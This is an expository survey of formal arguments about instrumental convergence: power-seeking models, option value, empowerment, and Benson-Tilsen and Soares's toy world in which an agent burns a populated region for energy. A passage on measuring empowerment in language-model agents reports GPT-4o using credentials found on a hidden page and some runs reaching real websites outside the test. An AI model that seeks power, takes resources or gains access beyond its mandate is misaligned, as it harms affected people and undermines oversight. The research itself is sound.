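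| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | Is more likely to choose A |

If A's menu contains everything on B's and more, A is never worse for the agent, because whatever it likes best on B's menu is also on A's. To show that A is sometimes better, we can use the case of three outcomes, where every possible lottery is a point in a triangle and each menu is a region without dents. For any lottery that is on A's menu but not B's, we can draw a straight line with that lottery on one side and all of B's menu on the other. A utility function that increases across the line toward the extra lottery ranks it above everything on B's menu. Slightly different utilities give the same ranking, so a random agent has some chance of sharing it.

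If the probabilities B offers lie in the interior of the set A offers, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others is certain to prefer A, because A always lets it do better than B. Suppose B offers only equal chances of three outcomes, while A also lets the agent move up to five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. The agent moves five points from its worst outcome to its best. This raises its expected utility by 0.05 times the difference in utility between the two, which is always more than zero.

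The permuted versions compare the sizes of menus whose contents differ, so their results are weaker. Suppose B offers a single lottery, with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, A's menu contains B's lottery plus another. Yet an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 chooses B, one with the opposite preference chooses A, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery makes no difference because the only agents that prefer it would have chosen A anyway.

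A bias towards A returns if A's menu contains a relabelled copy of B's menu that can be adjusted slightly in every direction. An agent that is almost indifferent between B's menu and the copy will choose A, because it can improve slightly on the copy. Other agents still choose B. For example, B might offer a 60% chance of outcome 1, while A offers a 60% chance of outcome 2 with small adjustments allowed. An agent that cares mainly about outcome 1 will choose B, because small adjustments don't make A's offer better for it.

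Tarsney argues that these results cover several goals on the usual lists. With some idealisation, an agent that survives can do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died, so surviving can't reduce its options. An agent can always ignore free information, so receiving it can't reduce its options either. Money, energy and computing power improve an agent's chances of achieving many goals, though Tarsney admits that supposing they help with every goal requires more idealisation.

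Gallow objects that some definitions make power trivially useful. Tarsney replies that the results are mathematically simple but still informative. Anyone who strictly prefers a wider menu will accept a sufficiently small risk to get it, so interiority predicts that agents will sometimes take risks to gain power. The more serious limitation, as Tarsney acknowledges, is that real choices seldom offer one menu that contains another, because most choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

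### Why no ranking of power is complete

Tarsney proves that, unless we know more about how an agent got its goals, no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts which one the agent will tend to choose.

Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/6 each.

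| Agent | Utilities of the four outcomes | Removing one | Raising one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent removes its one bad outcome and is certain of a good one, while the hard-to-please agent gains more by raising the chance of the only outcome it wants. Tarsney's conditions allow a population made up almost entirely of either type, so they don't determine which position a random agent will probably choose.

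Tarsney considers a measure that averages, over every possible set of outcomes, the highest probability that the agent could give to each set. In this example, both positions score about 0.65. They therefore tie, even in a population where nearly every agent would make the same choice.

For these two positions, the agent prefers to remove an outcome if the middle two of its four utilities add up to more than the lowest and highest together, and to raise one if they add up to less. Under Gallow's assumptions these cases are equally likely, because reflecting the utilities turns one into the other. Gallow's model therefore gives a definite answer of even odds where Tarsney's gives none, but only because it assumes that easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents are equally common.

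### Near-absolute power

Tarsney's incompleteness result matters less if an agent has a chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no other menu can be better. In the four-outcome example, absolute power is worth 1 to both agents.

Suppose an attempt to gain it fails with probability *p*, and that success is worth 1 and failure 0. The attempt is then worth 1 − *p*. If the hard-to-please agent can otherwise raise the probability of its favourite outcome to 1/2, it should make the attempt whenever the risk of failure is below 50%. The easy-to-please agent would expect 5/6 from the same alternative, so it should accept a risk of at most 1 in 6. If it can remove its bad outcome instead, it already expects 1 and should accept no risk.

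Absolute power is unlikely, but small changes to an agent's options change their value only slightly, so near-absolute power is worth almost as much. Suppose an agent can give any outcome a 97% chance, leaving 1% for each of the other three. This power is worth 0.97 to the hard-to-please agent and 0.99 to the easy-to-please one. The easy-to-please agent would still rather rule out its bad outcome, so near-absolute power doesn't beat every alternative. Tarsney accepts this, but expects most agents to find such power tempting unless they already have very good prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it.

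The argument therefore applies mainly to agents with a realistic chance of controlling almost everything. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many strong agents, where even the most powerful can't hope for complete control and seeking power may mean giving up a quiet private life. In that world, knowing that power is a convergent goal may be of little help in predicting what an agent will do.

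An agent can have power in Tarsney's sense without reducing anyone else's. If several friends are ordering pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have absolute power over the order. One agent's power limits another's only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly rivalrous in those cases, but he doesn't prove anything about when an agent would try to disempower others.

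### Where the two accounts conflict

Some of the apparent disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney arises because they compare different things. Gallow's equal-odds result is about two acts or two complete plans, while Tarsney's results are about two menus. An agent may be equally likely to prefer either of two particular plans and still be more likely to choose the move that leads to the larger set of plans. Gallow's prize example and Tarsney's inclusion result both reflect the advantage of having more to choose from.

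They do disagree about survival, mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Suppose an agent can die now, or live and then either do nothing or build a bridge. On Tarsney's idealisation, dying and living idly lead to the same outcome, so living makes every outcome of dying available, plus the bridge. Half of random agents prefer the bridge, so they live. The rest are indifferent between dying and living idly, and if they toss a coin, half of them live too, so a random agent lives with probability 3/4.

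Gallow describes outcomes in enough detail to record what the agent did, so dying and living idly count as different worlds, and an agent may prefer either. Living still leads to two possible worlds and dying to only one, so an agent with independent random desires chooses to live with probability 2/3. In this case, both approaches favour survival.

The two models make different predictions about Russian roulette. Gallow treats being alive after one round and being alive after two as different outcomes, and these extra outcomes make the agent likely to play. If the only outcomes are ending up alive or dead, the agent plays if it prefers death and takes the safe option if it prefers life, so the probability that it plays is one half. Much of what either model predicts therefore depends on how many distinctions we assume the agent cares about.

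Gallow argues for the finer description because real agents can care about how things happen. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of π may prefer not to interrupt its work to gather more computing power. If outcomes include such interruptions, the menu available after gathering resources cannot contain the outcome in which the agent never stopped calculating, so Tarsney's inclusion result no longer applies.

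Tarsney accepts that an agent might be averse to seeking power, in which case it isn't guaranteed to choose the wider set of options. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, we should think an aversion no more likely than an attraction, so there could still be a bias towards power on average. That seems right, but the stronger the aversion or attraction, the less we can predict from the number of options.

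Thorstad takes Gallow's work to show that we can't conclude an agent will seek power in dangerous ways if we assume almost nothing about it. We would need to know something about its design, how it learns and the environment it was trained in. Tarsney's incompleteness proof supports this conclusion, although Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim that agents tend to seek power.

### What it means to promote a goal

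Another objection is to the idea that resources "promote" almost any goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what promotion is, and that the available accounts don't support his worrying conclusion.

The obvious account is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, which requires a baseline for comparison. Suppose the baseline is the chance of success before the act, and consider a young academic who wants a permanent post. The academic has an 88% chance of publishing regularly, a 10% chance of publishing now and then, and a 2% chance of never publishing. These habits give a 95%, 75% and 0.1% chance of the post respectively, so the overall chance is about 91%. Publishing now and then would lower it to 75%, so it would count as working against the goal, even though it is far better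 than never publishing.

Comparing an act with doing nothing also fails to settle whether the act promotes a goal. If an applicant will get a job only by leaving the employer alone, doing nothing promotes the goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with a specific alternative. Publishing now and then promotes the academic's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

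On this view, whether pursuing extreme resources promotes an agent's goals, as Bostrom argues, depends on the alternative. It promotes almost any goal better than pursuing no resources, but that is worrying only if agents often have to choose between the two. Sharadin suggests that we could prevent this by guaranteeing every agent a basic income. It would be worrying if pursuing extreme resources also promoted almost any goal better than pursuing moderate resources, but for many goals it doesn't. Someone who wants a stick of chewing gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

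Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. On this view, an agent that aims to count every grain of sand promotes its goal by counting another grain, but not by getting rich, unless wealth is part of the goal. This version of the objection is less persuasive, because it would also mean that buying a counting machine does not promote the goal until the machine starts counting. Sharadin notes that defenders of the view usually combine it with an account based on probability, which brings back the question of what to compare.

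The comparison with moderate resources is the stronger challenge, though some goals have no stopping point. An agent that wants as many digits of π as possible could always use another computer. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that most goals are like this, and that even for such a goal, pursuing extreme resources is harder than pursuing moderate ones and can fail in worse ways. More resources may therefore be useful to an agent without being worth pursuing.

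Sharadin's point about comparison doesn't undermine Tarsney's results, which already compare one position with another. But the chewing gum example does show how little those results may imply about behaviour. Suppose someone with a dollar has only a 99.9% chance of getting the gum, because the shop might be shut. A million dollars might raise that chance by paying for a taxi to another shop, but by at most 0.1 percentage points. An agent that wanted only the gum would accept the million as a gift, but wouldn't take even a 1% risk of missing out on the gum to get it.

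## Why uncertainty makes flexibility valuable

In the models so far, the agent had a definite goal and only the observer was unsure what it was. But an agent may itself be unsure what it will want or what it will face, and this can lead it to give something up to keep its options open. For example, a school-leaver who hasn't chosen a career doesn't yet know which qualifications will matter, and so has a reason to collect broad ones.

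### Choosing a menu before choosing from it

The economist David Kreps modelled a person who picks a menu now and one item from it later. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), a menu is always at least as good as any part of it, and two menus combined can be strictly better than either one alone. That would be odd in someone who knew what they wanted. A diner who is certain to order steak should value "steak or fish" exactly as much as "steak". Kreps proved that, given one further consistency condition, a person with such preferences chooses as if uncertain about future tastes. The value of a menu is then a sum over possible tastes *s*, each contributing the value of its best item:

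V(menu) = Σₛ max u(x, s), where x ranges over the menu

Suppose you are booking a restaurant for next week and don't know whether you will be in the mood for a hearty meal or a light one. In a hearty mood, you would value steak at 6, fish at 2 and soup at 1. In a light mood, you would value steak at 1, fish at 5 and soup at 3.

| Menu | Best in hearty mood | Best in light mood | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
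| Steak | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Fish | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Steak, fish | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Steak, fish, soup | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Adding fish to the steak menu raises its value by 4. Adding soup does nothing, because soup is never the best dish.

The POWER score has the same form, since it averages the best an agent can do over many reward functions, but there the uncertainty belongs to an observer, which doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its options open. A stranger who knows nothing about a diner may reasonably guess that the diner will choose the restaurant with the longer menu. But the diner will pay extra for a menu that also offers fish if she might want either fish or steak, and not if she is set on steak.

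The "as if" in Kreps's result is important. Someone who simply likes long menus, and rates each one by the number of dishes on it, fits the formula perfectly. We only have to invent one mood for each dish, in which that dish is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. So we can't tell from someone's choices between menus whether they want options as a means or for their own sake.

### What waiting is worth

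Uncertainty about the world works much like uncertainty about tastes. Suppose two states of the world are equally likely, and an agent can carry out one of two projects. The first project yields 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other does the reverse.

| What the agent does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Commits now | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Waits, but learns nothing | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
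| Waits for a signal that is right 70% of the time | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Waits until it knows the state | 10 |

The agent should give up at most 2 units of payoff to wait for the signal and at most 5 to wait for certainty. It should give up nothing to wait if it will learn nothing. If the agent is impatient, delay also reduces the value of the payoff. With a discount factor of γ, waiting one step for the signal is worth 7γ, which is more than the 5 from acting now only if γ is above 0.71.

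Economists first applied this reasoning to the preservation of nature. Once a developer floods a valley, it can't become wild again, and nobody knows in advance how much people will come to value wild valleys. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that uncertainty about environmental costs will in some important cases justify restricting development. They call the extra value of holding back quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

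Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, wrote it as a difference between two ways of valuing the future. A planner who leaves the valley alone today can learn what it is worth and then pick the better use. A planner who ignores the prospect of learning picks the use that looks better on average:

quasi-option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

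In the two-project example, this value is 10 − 5 = 5 with full information. It cannot be negative, because a planner can always ignore what it learns. Fisher stresses that flexibility and information are valuable only together. An agent gains nothing by postponing a decision if it will learn nothing in the meantime, and it cannot use new information if it has already committed.

Business investment has the same structure. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the idea widely known in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, and Pindyck gave a simple case in his 1990 paper *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*. A firm can build a factory for $800 that makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there forever. The interest rate is 10%.

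If the firm builds now, its expected income is worth $1,100 today, so it gains $300 on average. The textbook rule is to invest whenever this figure is positive. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $386. We can see why by taking the two prices separately:

- If the price rises, building now gains $800 and waiting gains $773. The firm misses $100 from the first widget but saves $73 by paying for the factory a year later.
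- If the price falls, building now loses $200 and waiting loses nothing.

Waiting therefore costs $27 in the good case and saves $200 in the bad one, for an average gain of $86. Pindyck calculates that the firm should have built the factory immediately if it had cost less than $642.

The size of the uncertainty matters too, because waiting for information helps only if it could change the decision. Suppose next year's price will be $125 or $75. The average is unchanged, and building now is still worth $300, but waiting is worth only $273. The factory would be profitable at either price, so the firm would build it anyway, and waiting would only delay the profit.

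Fisher argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck option value are the same thing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they can differ. In one of his examples a project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal probability. Take a discount rate of 0.9:

- Investing now is worth 1.
- Waiting and then investing regardless is worth 0.9.
- Waiting, learning the result and investing only if it is good is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.35.

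Quasi-option value measures what learning adds once the agent has decided to wait, which is 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures how much the agent gains over its best now-or-never choice, which is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. Both lead to the same decision if used correctly, but only the second directly shows whether to wait. With a discount factor of 0.6, waiting and learning is worth 0.9, so the agent should invest at once and get 1, even though the quasi-option value is still 0.3.

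Several things can remove the advantage of waiting. Pindyck mentions a patent about to expire, and a rival about to enter a market that has room for only one firm. Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting, as when an oil company has to drill to find out what is underground. Acting and waiting can also both be irreversible. A government that delays cutting pollution may be stuck with the pollution, but if it acts early it may be stuck with expensive equipment it turns out not to need. The advice to keep options open can't settle that choice until someone works out which loss is worse.

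This mechanism is also hard to reconcile with the idea that agents grab whatever they can. Pindyck's firm does best by not building. A steel plant can make only steel, so a firm that buys one has more capital but fewer choices. Uncertainty favours resources that can still be put to many uses, such as cash or unused land, but only while there is something left to learn.

### Options as a built-in drive

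An agent need not calculate any of this if it simply likes having options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a measure that could serve as such a drive in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They called it empowerment. Imagine that an agent carries out a sequence of *n* actions and then reads its sensors. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that its choice of actions could transmit to that reading:

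empowerment = max I(actions; later sensor reading)

Here I is mutual information, the amount one learns about either quantity by observing the other. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions. When each sequence of actions has only one possible result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

Klyubin and colleagues' simplest example is an endless square grid. At each step the agent can stay put or move one cell in any of four directions, and it always senses where it is. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells.

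| Steps | Action sequences | Cells within reach | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 3.70 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 7.79 |

A box on the grid that the agent can see and push raises five-step empowerment near the box to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can control the box's position as well as its own. A box that the agent can't push blocks some routes, which lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. A pushable box that the agent can't see doesn't change empowerment.

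An agent has little empowerment if its actions have unreliable effects. Suppose an agent has two buttons, each meant to light a different lamp. The agent has 1 bit of empowerment if the buttons always work, but only 0.12 bits if each button lights the wrong lamp 30% of the time. A dead agent has none because it can't affect anything, so an agent that maximised empowerment would avoid death even if it had no other goal.

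Unlike Kreps's formula, empowerment gives weight to outcomes nobody wants. Adding soup to the menu would increase a diner's empowerment even if she will never order it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) brings goals back in by comparing empowerment, measured in bits, with log₂ N, the uncertainty about which of N equally likely goals a person has. With eight goals, this is 3 bits. Someone who wants to be able to bring about any one of eight distinct outcomes needs at least 3 bits of influence, and influence over anything else doesn't help with those eight.

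In a companion paper, also called *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues point out that deaths are a poor source of information for evolution, and that a small population has few of them. They suggest that evolution may instead have given organisms a drive to seek empowerment as a general-purpose guide. Sugar near a bacterium, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account would all be special cases of it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, and they can say so without imagining their whole lives with and without it. Salge and colleagues present the evolutionary account as a hypothesis for which the evidence is not yet conclusive. A simulated agent that behaves sensibly when it maximises empowerment doesn't establish that any animal maximises it.

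An empowerment-maximiser won't go anywhere that reduces its options, even if its owner needs it there. It can also end up with no reason to prefer one move to another. In a maze of 100 cells, an agent that looks far enough ahead can reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, wherever it stands. Salge and colleagues call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that valued only options would therefore seek more control only until there was nothing more it could affect, or until its sensors could no longer detect the difference.

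When several agents share a world, each agent's empowerment depends on what the others do. Salge and colleagues describe some simulations in which one agent can gain control only if another loses it, and others in which selfish agents all end up with a lot of control. The single-agent formula doesn't carry over directly to such cases, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) develops a version for interacting agents.

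### Measuring empowerment in language-model agents

Counting distinct states is harder for an agent that browses the web than for one on a grid, because two differently worded pages may describe the same situation. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, trained a neural network to recognise when different texts describe similar states, and used it to estimate how much an agent's actions affect what it later observes. They measured the influence agents exert through the actions they choose, rather than the maximum they could exert.

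On a web-browsing benchmark with four kinds of site, estimated empowerment rose with the agents' rewards on three of them (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94). The shopping site showed no such relation, because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. In a grid game, removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting cut empowerment from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

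In another test, agents had to find a username and password on a hidden page before they could use a shop's administration panel. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, logged in during 137 of 182 attempts at various tasks. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when it typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, but the estimate can. The estimator had no information that logging in mattered, so a measure like this might help people notice when an agent gains access it shouldn't have.

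The measure also gave some false alarms. One model scored high on a copy of the discussion site Reddit because 40% of its runs went to real websites outside the test. On a customer-service test where every model did badly, the smallest models scored highest because they made up many invalid commands and received many different error messages. Song and colleagues accept that having more options doesn't necessarily mean a stronger position, since one good job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Their results also measure how much influence agents had without showing whether the agents wanted it; GPT-4o, for example, logged in because its tasks required it to.

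### Causal entropic forces

In a bolder proposal from physics, *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) described a force that pushes a system towards states with a greater variety of possible future paths. They measured variety by entropy, which is high when there are many paths and all are about equally likely. The force points in the direction that increases this entropy fastest. In one simulation, it makes a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot swing up and balance upside down. Hewitt (2013) explains in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces* that the pendulum has more ways to move next from this position. Wissner-Gross and Freer reported that simple forms of tool use and cooperation also emerged, and suggested that they had found a possible thermodynamic basis for adaptive behaviour.

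Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, found a gap in the original paper's mathematics. If time moves in steps and the random jolts to a system are the same everywhere, path entropy doesn't vary with position and the force is zero. For example, a particle that moves left or right at random has 1,024 equally likely paths over ten steps, wherever it starts. A force can appear if the jolts vary from place to place. In continuous time, Kappen argues, the entropy depends on a quantity that the paper doesn't specify.

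In the *New Yorker*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis criticized Wissner-Gross's larger ambitions, which included software for everything from military deployment to financial investment. They argued that one-size-fits-all solutions almost never work. The science writer Philip Ball at first objected to their criticism, then partly backed down in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013). He still found the paper interesting and soberly presented, but decided that Marcus and Davis were mainly criticizing claims Wissner-Gross had made outside it, especially in a video for a start-up called Entropica.

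The simulations show what would happen if a system were subject to such a force, but real pendulums hang down, so the idea is more useful as a rule for designing controllers than as a discovery about nature. As a design rule, it has a weakness that empowerment avoids, because it doesn't distinguish variety the agent controls from variety it doesn't control. For example, a gambler at a roulette table has many possible futures but very little control over which one occurs.

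*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) presents a more modest version of the principle, as a way for an observer to make predictions while knowing as little as possible. If every final option is equally likely, and one move leads to two of them while another leads to three, the observer should expect the second move 60% of the time. Like the earlier counts, this one depends on which final options we treat as different.

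### Do people pay to keep options open?

In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely tested how people respond to disappearing options, using a computer game with three doors. Clicking on a door took the player into a room, and each further click there earned a small random sum. Players had 100 clicks, and changing rooms used one up. For some players, an unvisited door shrank with every click they made elsewhere and vanished after 15. Many rushed back to save a door, even though the rooms paid the same on average and they gained nothing by doing so. In his book *Predictably Irrational*, Ariely reports that players with vanishing doors earned about 15% less than players whose doors didn't vanish.

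Players still worked to stop doors disappearing when they knew more about the payoffs, had more practice or had to pay an obvious fee. They did so even in the last experiment, where they could bring a vanished door back whenever they liked, so letting it go did not reduce their flexibility. Shin and Ariely concluded that a dislike of loss explains the behaviour better than a desire for flexibility. This weakens the study's support for the convergence claim, though it shows that people can hold on to options well after they stop being useful.

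Franziska Brändle and colleagues looked for empowerment itself in a much larger study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), which analysed 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. They found that players favoured objects that seemed likely to lead to many further objects, as well as combinations that seemed likely to work immediately. The effect disappeared in a version without recognisable objects, where players couldn't use their knowledge of the world to guess what would lead where.

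Brändle and colleagues see this as an intrinsic drive. The game makes that hard to establish, because the point of playing is to discover objects, and a player who wants to find as many as possible has an ordinary instrumental reason to prefer those that lead to many others. The study does show that people can judge which things open up further possibilities and act on that judgment without instructions. In other experiments, mentioned in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), people carrying out a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and did better when their empowerment was high.

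### When fewer options are better

Kreps assumed that a menu is never worse than any part of it. People who keep no biscuits in the house don't behave that way. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), gave a formula for them. Each item has a value *u*, which reflects the person's considered view, and a temptation *v*:

V(menu) = max(u + v) − max v

Suppose salad has a value of 10 and no temptation, while cake has a value of 4 and a temptation of 5. A menu with only salad is worth 10, and one with only cake is worth 4. If both are on offer, the person still chooses salad, but having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value to 5. If the cake's temptation were 8, the person would give in, and the menu would be worth 4. Either way, the person is better off at a restaurant that doesn't serve cake. *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite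 choice settings* (Gorno, 2016) shows that an additive formula can describe choices between finite menus even without Kreps's two main conditions, so this kind of formula can model a dislike of options as well as a liking for them.

An option can also hurt its holder because of how other people respond to it, so giving it up can help. In Thomas Schelling's example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would accept $16,000 if she couldn't get more. They would normally haggle over the difference. But suppose the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller knows this, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

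But the buyer could do this only because he had the option of making a bet he couldn't get out of. An agent may therefore want more power now to have fewer choices later. This makes it harder to recognise power-seeking by counting the choices an agent keeps. It also limits the argument for flexibility to cases where nobody else responds to which options the agent has, and where its later self can be trusted to choose well among them.

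Finally, even an agent whose only aim is to have options has to discard most of them before it can decide what to do, because there are too many to evaluate. An agent on the open grid that plans ten steps ahead has nearly ten million action sequences to consider, although they lead to only 221 cells. Salge and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible when noise is added. One remedy they describe is to look a few steps ahead, keep only the handful of sequences that contribute most to empowerment, and plan onwards from where those end.

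## Why resources are gathered before they are spent

A refundable ticket or an unsigned contract keeps one choice open, while money keeps many open because its owner can decide later what to spend it on. An agent with unsettled plans therefore has a reason to hold resources. An agent that knows exactly what it wants may still have a reason to hold them, because some resources grow if left unspent.

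### Why exchangeable goods are worth holding

In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the economist Carl Menger asked why traders give up useful goods for metal disks they have no use for. He answered that goods differ in how easily their owners can sell them at the going price. Someone who has to sell corn or cotton on an organised market loses a few pence at most, but may lose a great deal on astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings. The traditional answer was that law or convention had created money, but Menger found no trustworthy record of any people making such a decision.

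Easily sold goods solve a problem in barter. If A wants what B has, B wants what C has, and C wants what A has, no two of them can make a direct swap. A trader with slow-selling goods therefore benefits from accepting something she doesn't want, as long as it sells more easily than what she brought. This works even for the first trader to try it, before anyone treats the good as money. Others notice her success and copy her, and each new person who accepts the good makes it easier to sell.

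Suppose a trader can take payment in coins or in a telescope, each worth £100, and will find out tomorrow what she needs. Exchanging the coins for something else costs her 2% of their value, and exchanging the telescope costs her 40%. If *p* is the chance that she will want the telescope itself, it is worth

100*p* + 60(1 − *p*)

to her, while the coins are worth £98. She should take the coins unless she is more than 95% sure that she will want the telescope.

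Money is this useful only where other people accept it. An agent with nobody to trade with needs resources it can convert on its own, such as the matter and energy Bostrom expects advanced agents to gather.

The philosopher John Rawls relied on a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it or what they would want from life. They would ask for *primary goods*, "things that every rational man is presumed to want", which include liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Rawls's claim is that people who live in a society want these goods even when their aims differ, and it leaves open how much anyone should give up to get more of them.

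### Saving for bad years

Uncertainty about income can also make people save. Suppose a household earns 10 this year, gets no interest on savings, and values every doubling of its spending equally. If it is sure to earn 10 again next year, it does best to save nothing. If it will earn either 5 or 15, with equal probability, its expected income is the same, but it does best to save 1.1 because the savings would help much more in a year of 5 than in a year of 15. Economists call this *precautionary saving*. It requires the value of an extra unit of spending to rise ever more steeply as spending falls. If that value rose at a steady rate, the household would again save nothing.

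A reform of China's state-owned firms in the late 1990s allowed economists to measure the effect. Before the reform, workers in these firms had about as much job security as government employees. The firms then laid off huge numbers of workers, while government employees kept their job security. He, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared the two groups and estimated that precautionary saving made up about 40% of the wealth that state-firm households accumulated between 1995 and 2002. Groups that were more vulnerable to the reform also saved more as a precaution.

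Such comparisons can mislead if cautious people choose safe jobs, because the people in risky jobs will then be those least inclined to save. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln (2005) used German reunification, which changed how risky East Germans' jobs were, to show that this sorting is large enough to matter. A study by He and colleagues reduced the problem by focusing on workers whose jobs the government had assigned. The San Francisco Fed's *Job Uncertainty and Chinese Household Savings* likens the two sectors before the reform to twins.

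The Chinese estimate is good evidence that people gather resources because they don't know what they will face. But by the same estimate, about 60% of the wealth comes from other motives. Precaution alone also doesn't explain saving without limit, because a household that could already live through several years of unemployment has little reason to save more as a precaution.

### Taking resources from places an agent doesn't care about

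An agent's need for resources can lead it to change parts of the world that have nothing to do with its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, study this with a model universe of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action may require certain resources, change the state of its region, and use up or yield resources. A resource can be anything that makes further actions possible, including a machine or a technique. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total.

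Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if it yields something new and returns everything it uses. Their example is building solar panels, which takes energy that the panels later replace. Their formal definition is stricter, because it requires each action to return at least what it used.

Suppose that an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region, and that the region offers a cheap lunch that doesn't tie up anything the agent needs elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three results:

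1. At least one of the agent's best plans includes taking resources from the region, because doing so can't hurt its goals.
2. If those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans include taking some.
3. This remains true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

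For example, if the agent can achieve a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 13 with them, it will take some of those resources whenever the state of the region affects its utility by less than 3.

These theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. To show how it might take nearly everything, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy world in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may value them more in some regions than in others.

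In a small example, the agent's home region starts as 0, 0, 0 and a second region, where people live, starts as 1, 0, 1. A 1 at home is worth 1 to the agent. The table shows the agent's best final result for three possible values of a 1 in the people's region, where X marks a burned bit.

| Value of a 1 in the people's region | Home region at the end | People's region at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | X, X, X |
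| 0.8 | 1, 1, X | 1, X, 1 |
| 1.5 | 1, X, X | 1, 1, 1 |

If the people like their region as it is, they lose out in all three cases. An indifferent agent burns the whole region for energy, and one that cares a great deal about the region remakes it to suit its own values. But the agent burns only as much of the region as it has a use for. If its home region started as 1, 1, 0, an indifferent agent would need to burn only one bit elsewhere.

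Several assumptions lead to this result:

- The agent finds the best possible plan, which requires it to be more or less omniscient.
- It cares about how each region ends up, and not about how or when that happens.
- Regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources.
- Resources in the pool don't decay, attract thieves or get in the way.
- Nothing that happens in a region can damage the agent, and it can predict how anyone living there will respond.
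- Some actions yield more than they use, and the agent has a use for what they yield.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real agents are neither omniscient nor separate from the world, and that the world has no sharp borders between regions. They also expect the theorems to seem trivial to readers who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

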